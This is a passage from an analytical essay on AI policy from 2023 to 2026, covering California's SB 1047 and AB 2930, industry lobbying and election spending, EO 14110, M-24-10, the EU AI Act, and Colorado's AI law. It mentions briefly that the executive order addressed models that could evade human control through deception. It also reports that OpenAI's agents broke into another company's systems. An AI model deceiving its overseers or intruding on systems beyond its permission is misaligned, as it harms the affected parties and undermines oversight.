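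Anthropic's position was less clear. Jack Clark, its co-founder, objected to licensing in June 2023 because it looked like picking winners, an objection close to Raji's. A year later he was still wary of giving governments power they would never return, writing that "policy is a ratchet" (quoted in Willison 2024). But in July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Senate that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before release and that legislation could make this compulsory, which would be very close to requiring a licence.

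Amodei put biological, cyber and radiological misuse first among the subjects for testing, but said the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. It would be odd to volunteer this if he only wanted to deflect attention from present harms, though a company can propose a slowdown that it expects never to happen.

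### Two California bills of 2024

AI companies risk little by making statements to Congress, because Congress seldom acts on them. California's legislature was much more likely to pass a bill, and in 2024 it considered one on catastrophic risk and another on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an automated decision system.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the first, SB 1047. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Their developers would have had to:

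- write a safety plan and follow it;
- keep the ability to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it made that judgement itself and did not need permission to release. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused serious harm, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million, in addition to any damages victims won in court.

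OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Ng and LeCun campaigned against it too, on the same side as the companies they had accused of wanting such rules.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had helped write SB 1047, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Its main request was that the state not punish developers before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, developers would write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Wiener conceded most of this, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. He did not agree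 to weaken the whistleblower protections, remove the checks on cloud customers or make audits optional. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said that California should probably pass the bill.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models without asking whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. (Cruz told the 2025 hearing that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration". The legislature had in fact approved it, and it contained no system of prior approval.)

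Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the second bill, AB 2930, which covered software that makes or heavily influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and similar matters. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), developers of these tools and organisations using them would have had to assess the risk of discrimination every year. If an assessment found a reasonable risk, they could not have sold or used the tool until they had reduced that risk. People would have had a right to know when a tool was used to assess them and to receive an explanation. If the decision was fully automated, they could also have asked for another process where technically feasible. Fines would have run to $10,000 per violation, and public prosecutors could have sought $25,000 per violation for discrimination.

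Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Legal Aid at Work supported AB 2930. So did Economic Security California Action, which was also a sponsor of SB 1047. The opponents were mostly organisations that use decision software, including banks, insurers and hospitals. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed the June 2024 version, so opposition to the bill doesn't by itself show hostility to civil rights.

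Google was the only leading AI developer listed as opposing the bill. It argued that anything illegal without AI should be illegal with it, and that the bill would create a separate standard for software. The legislature had already changed "unjustified" to "unlawful" in the bill's definition of discrimination, as Google had asked. A business coalition made a similar argument in CCIA's *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (2024). It accepted the aim of reducing bias but noted that biased decisions occur with or without new technology.

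In the announcement from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2024), a Microsoft official said the company was "proud to support AB 2930". Workday, which sells personnel software, also supported the bill. By July neither company appeared on the committee's list of supporters or opponents. *California Lawmakers Propose AI Bill to Combat Algorithmic Bias* (Werner, 2024) reports that the August version applied mainly to employment. The bill never reached a final vote. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg (LegiScan, *Bill Sponsors*).

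| Company | Licensing in 2023 | SB 1047 (catastrophe) | AB 2930 (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For, on future models | Against | No position listed in July |
| Anthropic | Clark against; Amodei for mandatory tests | Cautiously favourable after amendments | No position listed in July |
| Google | Against a new AI regulator | Against | Against |
| Microsoft | For | No endorsement | For in February, unlisted in July |
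| xAI | No company position; Musk had signed the pause letter | Musk in favour | No position listed in July |

If companies wanted safety rules to fend off civil-rights rules, they should have backed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, and fought AB 2930, the bill on discrimination. Google fought both. Microsoft publicly backed AB 2930 and did not endorse SB 1047, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. OpenAI put its effort into stopping SB 1047, which addressed the risk that Altman had warned of.

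xAI comes closest to the predicted pattern. In 2025 it agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI while attacking the code's copyright provisions as overreach. That is roughly what using safety as a shield would look like, though xAI was also a newcomer with a larger rival to catch, and Musk's worries about AI are older than the company.

The comparison has limits. AB 2930 would have cost an insurer more than OpenAI, so the AI laboratories' silence on it is weak evidence of their view of civil-rights law. SB 1047 did not require licences, so a company could oppose it and still support licensing.

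Companies also used the distraction argument in the other direction. In 2024, Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* quoted Meta's Nick Clegg as wanting less talk of "speculative future risks" and more of current problems such as labelling AI-generated content. The article, written by a member of the safety community, argued that industry lobbying dwarfed both camps. IBM had about ten full-time lobbyists on AI and Meta had thirty. OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation.

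### Liability

Companies may have opposed SB 1047 because they object to liability more than to licensing. The cost of a licence is fairly predictable, and a company can cite its licence as evidence of good conduct. The cost of a lawsuit after a disaster has no upper limit, and the largest developers could lose the most.

OpenAI's answers in 2023 fit this explanation. Altman readily agreed that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue, he said the question was "beyond my area of legal expertise", though he accepted that companies should have clear responsibility. In writing, OpenAI suggested that developers, the businesses that build on their models and individual users should share liability, and that strict liability might lead companies to censor their products.

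California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's broad duty of care and set much lower fines, and Anthropic endorsed it.

But the explanation works less well for Anthropic in 2024, which asked for less enforcement before a disaster and accepted liability after one. It also doesn't explain why Google opposed AB 2930, which carried small penalties. Reluctance to accept new obligations explains most of these cases without a separate theory about liability.

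### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Those sums look tiny beside the election money that followed.

In August 2025, technology investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports a single set of national AI rules in place of differing state laws. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

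Other committees, some with Anthropic's backing, spent money on candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. CNBC added up the filings to 20 October 2026, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays its totals:

| Side | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | about $26 million | about $8 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

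The most expensive fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary 39 per cent to 35. The Intercept's count of the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the two networks' total spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

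The spending slowed after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* notes that the network supported dozens of winners and that most of its money went to candidates who already looked safe.

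Public First, which Anthropic backs, also had mixed results. It supported several losing Republicans through an affiliate. It gave $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener, who was ahead in his race for Congress when UA.News published *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry was united behind safety rules. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a safety law, while Anthropic was helping to pay for the campaign on the other side. Brockman's money was his own rather than OpenAI's, and Andreessen had opposed such rules all along, so the donations don't establish OpenAI's position as a company. They do show that the charge of regulatory capture is too broad when made against "the AI industry" as a whole.

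### The companies' turn in 2026

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had renewed that charge in October 2025. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Clark published an essay on why people should fear AI. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

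In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. lzwjava's *The AI Policy Shift*, an AI-written summary that should be read with some caution, describes the essay as a move from transparency rules to licensing before release. In its account, the government could block a model only over four specified risks, with protections against favouritism. If the summary is right, Anthropic had returned to roughly the position Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, after asking California in 2024 for less enforcement before any harm had occurred.

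Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which would cover only the largest developers and override some state laws. OpenAI followed on 9 September with a call for mandatory national rules, after its own agents had broken into another company's systems that summer (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). That month Brockman also backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, which might reflect the same change in position or just doubts about an unpopular investment.

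The two companies also backed two California bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another Bauer-Kahan bill, would have made AI auditors register with the state. If the version of SB 813 that the companies backed still included the legal protection, their support fits the liability explanation well.

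Some of this does look like capture. A company that writes its own regulation will rarely choose terms it cannot meet, and OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the safety staff that a newcomer would have to hire. Overriding state laws could also benefit them. That would be capture if the federal rule were weaker than the state rules it replaced, since a company can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by shutting out rivals. Anthropic's draft is in tension with its funding of election committees on the side that favours more power for the states.

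The charge of entrenchment is weaker, because a bill that covers only the largest developers imposes costs on the companies proposing it and exempts most of their rivals. Anthropic had also just seen how a powerful regulator can hurt an incumbent, when the government imposed export controls that disrupted access to its Fable and Mythos models for about two weeks before lifting them around the start of July. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described the continuing arrangement as "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. The arrangement rests on executive power rather than a licensing law, so it doesn't change the verdict on legislation, but it is not what one would expect if the government were acting on Anthropic's behalf.

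The timing also counts against the original charge. If the warnings of 2023 were a way to obtain rules, OpenAI should have pushed hardest in 2023 and 2024, when legislators were receptive and considering a bill. It began to support mandatory rules only after several states had passed laws, the public had turned against the industry and its own agents had caused a serious incident. Genuine alarm and a wish to shape rules that now looked inevitable would each explain OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026, so we cannot infer its motive from that behaviour.

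### What the records can settle

Lobbying disclosures are not much help in determining motive, because even a complete record would show what Altman asked for but not why. The records are also incomplete. Federal filings list how much an organisation spent, which issues and bills it worked on, and which parts of government it contacted, but not which side it took. A trade association can oppose a bill while its members stay quiet, and election filings don't trace money to its source when it passes through a newly formed company.

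The capture forecast, that large companies would lobby for licensing and the resulting rules would shut out open models, was **not borne out** by the end of 2025 or in 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences in 2023 but had turned against prior approval by 2025, and in 2026 still no American or European rule had shut out open models. The claim that companies used extinction warnings to obtain rules was also **not borne out** by their conduct up to the end of 2025, since most of them fought the main bill that the warnings inspired. A broader charge, that companies try to shape regulation to suit themselves once they expect it, is **partly right** given the shift in 2026. Whether anyone signed the 2023 statement with that in mind **cannot be tested**, and neither can Bender's claim that the warnings were a deliberate distraction.

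The safety side also misjudged the companies. The Future of Life Institute's view of their leaders implied that the companies would welcome a rule binding everyone. SB 1047 would have bound every large developer doing business in California, but OpenAI and Google opposed it. At the end of 2025, the expectation that such companies would support binding rules was **not borne out**. The main exception was Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. By late 2026 the expectation was **partly** borne out, because OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting mandatory rules. Google, whose AI chief had also signed the extinction statement, had so far agreed only to the voluntary White House accord.

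## Civil rights in the AI rules of 2023 and 2024

Raji and Venkatasubramanian predicted that lawmakers worried about extinction would neglect bias, privacy and the AI systems already in use. The best test of this prediction is the rules that governments wrote in late 2023 and 2024. The warnings about extinction were still recent then, and governments did not begin withdrawing or weakening many of their AI rules until 2025.

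A government can neglect civil rights by leaving them out of its rules, by writing protections that nobody enforces, or by putting protections in a form that the next government can quickly cancel. Each failing needs different evidence, so each gets its own score as of the end of 2024.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), lists eight guiding principles. The first is safety and security, and the fourth is equity and civil rights.

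Section 4.2 is the part closest to the extinction warnings. It required the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on powerful general-purpose models that could, for example, evade human control through deception or help non-experts build biological weapons. Companies had to describe their training plans, protection against theft and adversarial test results. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

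Section 7, on civil rights, gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The health department had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use to run public benefits, including ways to detect unjust denials and let people appeal to a human. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring, and the housing department had to write guidance on discrimination in tenant screening. Both published their guidance in spring 2024.

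Section 4.2 was tougher on companies than Section 7. It used the Defense Production Act, an emergency-powers law, to compel them to hand over information, while Section 7 mostly directed agencies to write reports and guidance and only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. This difference supports the critics less than it appears to, because a president cannot create a new discrimination law by order, and existing civil-rights laws already applied to companies that used AI. The reporting duty was also weaker in practice than on paper. By the end of 2024, outsiders knew of no released model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not finished it.

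Section 10.1 contains the order's strongest civil-rights provision, which required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The practices listed in the order came partly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian had co-written. His work became a basis for binding rules on federal agencies the month Politico published his warning about Congress.

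### A benefits tool under the budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget issued those rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the memorandum, an AI system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Agencies had to presume that some uses qualified, such as screening job applicants, predicting crime and deciding who receives benefits. They had until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum practices for rights-impacting systems or stop using them.

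For example, an agency might buy a model that scores applications for a disability benefit and refuses those with low scores. The agency would first have to write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data. It would then test the model in realistic conditions, and an office not directly involved in developing the model would review the results.

The agency would also have to check for discrimination by looking for data that could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race, and by comparing the model's accuracy across demographic groups. If the model wrongly refused 4 per cent of eligible white applicants and 9 per cent of eligible black applicants, the agency would have to judge whether the gap was significant, because the memo sets no numerical limit. It would have to reduce a gap that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful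 bias, and stop using the model for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

Before launch, the agency would consult the people affected. Afterwards it would monitor the model, review it at least once a year and tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision. Where practicable, they could appeal to a human or opt out of the automated process.

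This is a demanding procedure, and it goes well beyond mentioning civil rights in a preamble. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace it to a decade of research and advocacy on AI's civil-rights harms. (Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she is partly describing her own work.)

The memo had gaps, though. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo did not cover national security systems. It gave the public no legal rights, so a rejected applicant could not sue an agency for skipping the tests. The ACLU called the memo "an important step, but only a step", because discriminatory uses of AI by state governments and others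 remained largely unchecked.

Agencies were late in complying with the rules. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that 37 agencies listed 1,757 uses of AI in December 2024, including 227 that could affect rights or safety. OMB gave agencies up to another year to bring 206 of those 227 into compliance, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Agencies had still finished impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent, according to *AI in Action*, another government summary. The December totals were incomplete, and by 23 January 2025 the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 351 uses that could affect rights or safety.

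### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the extinction warnings, and aimed it mainly at the kinds of systems that AI ethics researchers study. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some practices, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk:

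- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including benefits and credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Companies that supply these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A supplier is exempt from these duties if it shows that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify for this exemption, so the duties should still apply to most tools for ranking job applicants.

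Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must record how and how often it will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to the regulator. In Europe, the disability-benefit agency would have to do this, as would a bank that scores borrowers or an insurer that uses AI to price life or health cover. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort job applications would be exempt from the assessment, but it would have to tell applicants about the system, and a rejected applicant could demand an explanation.

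The history of Article 27 gives each side some support. The European Parliament added the assessment to its version of the Act in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, and required it of nearly every user of a high-risk system. Negotiators narrowed that requirement in December. General-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal had not covered, took up much of the final talks, which may have left less time to negotiate the rights provisions. But governments also had their own reasons to resist those provisions, especially on police use of biometrics, and the rights provisions remained a much larger part of the Act than the rules for general-purpose models.

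None of these duties had taken effect by the end of 2024. The first bans were due in February 2025 and most of the high-risk duties in August 2026, a date the EU has since postponed.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado went further than any other American state. In May 2024 it enacted SB 24-205, which covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The organisations using the systems also had to have a risk-management programme, complete yearly impact assessments, tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. The law set no compute threshold and did not address extinction.

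Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the start to June 2026. A working group that included legislators and the governor's office then tried to reach an agreement.

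Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The technology vendor Enterprise DNA reports that a court order halted enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 law would therefore never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

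| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the decision | A "substantial factor" | Must "materially influence" it |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, human appeal | Much the same, with an explanation within 30 days |
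| Small businesses | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

The new law still has some force. It sets a maximum fine of $20,000 per violation and requires that anyone who reviews a decision have real authority to overturn it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law voids contract terms that would shield a company from the cost of its own discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). But a company no longer has to check a tool for bias before using it, so a rejected applicant can learn that software helped to reject her without learning whether it rejects women more often than men.

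Even the weaker version of the law was not quite settled. Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules on disclosure by the day the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups told him his proposals left too little time to comply. LawFuel regarded it as an open question whether the law would survive a federal preemption challenge, in which Washington would claim the power to override it.

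Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to mounting concern about overregulation, which was also behind federal efforts to override state AI laws. Extinction warnings do not explain this decline, and legislators did not drop civil rights to make room for a law on catastrophic risk. The lawsuit fits part of the critics' suspicion, because Musk had signed the pause letter and supported California's catastrophe bill before his company challenged Colorado's discrimination law. But the case was a constitutional challenge and did not depend on extinction being the more urgent problem.

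### New York City's hiring audits

New York City adopted Local Law 144, a rule against biased hiring tools, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, so its results can already be examined. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though it risks a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

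For a study published in January 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 students check 391 employers' websites for these disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without these disclosures is exempt or ignoring the law.

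The city did little to check whether companies complied. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

This is strong evidence that a civil-rights rule can exist and do very little, but it only weakly supports the distraction claim, since the city wrote the law more than a year before the extinction warnings. The law's narrow scope, small fines and reliance on complaints are enough to explain the result.

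### The Bletchley summit and Congress

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, better supports the critics' case. The government limited the summit mainly to frontier models and the dangers of misuse and loss of control. It described bias and discrimination as serious but left them largely to other forums.

More than 100 organisations objected to the UK's 2023 AI summit in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) quotes their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". According to UNI Global Union, one of the signatories, the organisations also called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape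 the rules. Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) made a similar objection.

The letter was right about the agenda, although one roundtable covered effects on society, including bias. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentions human rights, fairness and privacy but then turns to frontier models, and the main institution Britain created around the summit was an institute for testing those models.

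It is harder to show that this focus spread to other governments. The US government worked on both problems in the same week. Biden signed his order on the day the groups released their letter, and OMB published its draft civil-rights memo on the day the summit opened. In London that same day, Vice-President Kamala Harris argued that if a faulty algorithm took away someone's health cover, that would be existential for him.

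By the end of 2024, Congress had passed no law specifically against algorithmic discrimination. Members had introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The act would have required companies to assess automated decisions, but no version passed either chamber. In 2024 a broad privacy bill at first included civil-rights protections and requirements to assess algorithms, but its sponsors removed them in June, and a House committee then cancelled its vote on the bill.

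However, Republican leaders' opposition explains the privacy bill's failure more directly than a lack of attention does. Congress had not legislated on extinction risk instead, and the licensing framework from Blumenthal and Hawley had not advanced either.

### Scores at the end of 2024

| Rule or forum | Civil rights in the text | In operation by the end of 2024 | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
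| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, mainly as instructions to agencies | Largely | A new president's signature |
| M-24-10 | Yes, in detail | Partly, with many extensions | A new memo |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in detail | Not yet | New EU legislation |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Yes, as its main purpose | Not yet | A new state law |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, as its only purpose | Barely | A new city law |
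| Bletchley declaration | Briefly | Not binding | Nothing to repeal |
| Congress | No statute | Nothing to enforce | Nothing to repeal |

The prediction that the new rules would leave out civil rights did not come true overall. It was right about Congress and fairly close on Bletchley, but the White House, the EU and Colorado all wrote substantial protections while the extinction warnings were prominent. The texts cannot show whether those protections would have been stronger without the warnings.

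The claim that protections would exist but go unenforced was partly correct. It closely matches what happened in New York City. Federal agencies were late but had done much of the work. The main duties in Europe and Colorado had not yet taken effect, so regulators could not yet enforce them.

The claim that protections would be easy to revoke was also partly correct, since it held for Biden's order and the memo but not for the EU's law. Donald Trump won the November 2024 election on a platform that promised to repeal the order, and he did so in January 2025. The repeal also ended the reporting duty for frontier models. The order's civil-rights and extinction-related provisions were equally easy to revoke because Biden had acted without Congress.

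## The 2025 policy retreat: what each side lost

In 2023 neither side predicted that the United States would adopt rules on both kinds of risk and cancel them within fifteen months. The cancellation is a useful test of the distraction claim because nobody had prepared for it. If extinction warnings had reduced support for civil-rights rules, those rules should have been cut back the most, and officials should have cited catastrophic risk as their reason for dropping them.

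### Trump's January orders

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancels 78 Biden-era actions in one list. Biden's order on racial equity comes first, and the AI order is 59th, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and didn't mention AI.

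The revocation of Biden's order ended the only federal duty on frontier developers to report their training plans and safety tests. It also ended the order's instructions on civil rights, though agencies had already carried out many of them. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil-rights groups, notes that agencies soon took down their guidance on bias in AI hiring tools and in tenant screening. Biden's order had commissioned the tenant-screening guidance.

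A second order, issued on 23 January, dealt with AI directly. In *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Until they finished, agencies were to grant every exemption the old rules allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise M-24-10, the memo that required bias tests for federal AI.

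### Two safety institutes get new names

On 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He began, "I’m not here to talk about AI safety" (CyberScoop, 2025), and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities, which included avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias from AI.

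Vance added that he was not throwing all safety concerns "out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). More than 60 countries then signed a joint statement without the United States, according to the Associated Press (2025). Britain did not sign either.

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle bias through other programmes, such as a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

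Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, said this was no real change because the staff had "always" had these priorities. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also claimed it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Both claims are hard to reconcile with what Rishi Sunak promised in 2023. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told the newspaper it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was leaving out.

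Kyle kept nearly everything that AI safety researchers cared about. The institute would go on studying chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. He also cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The American institute had a worse year. It had signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Congress did not make the institute permanent, although Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that groups representing Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying it to do so.

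In February 2025, staff at the US AI Safety Institute faced the threat of large job cuts at NIST, which houses the institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks.

The institute also had to reword its research agreements. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for its outside partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. If so, the same revision removed the terms that safety and ethics researchers each used for their own work. I know of no official published copy that confirms the wording, but Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, also found that the directive on ideological bias had begun to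 reach NIST's scientists and their partners.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He then assigned the centre national-security work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

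### Whether the testing really survived

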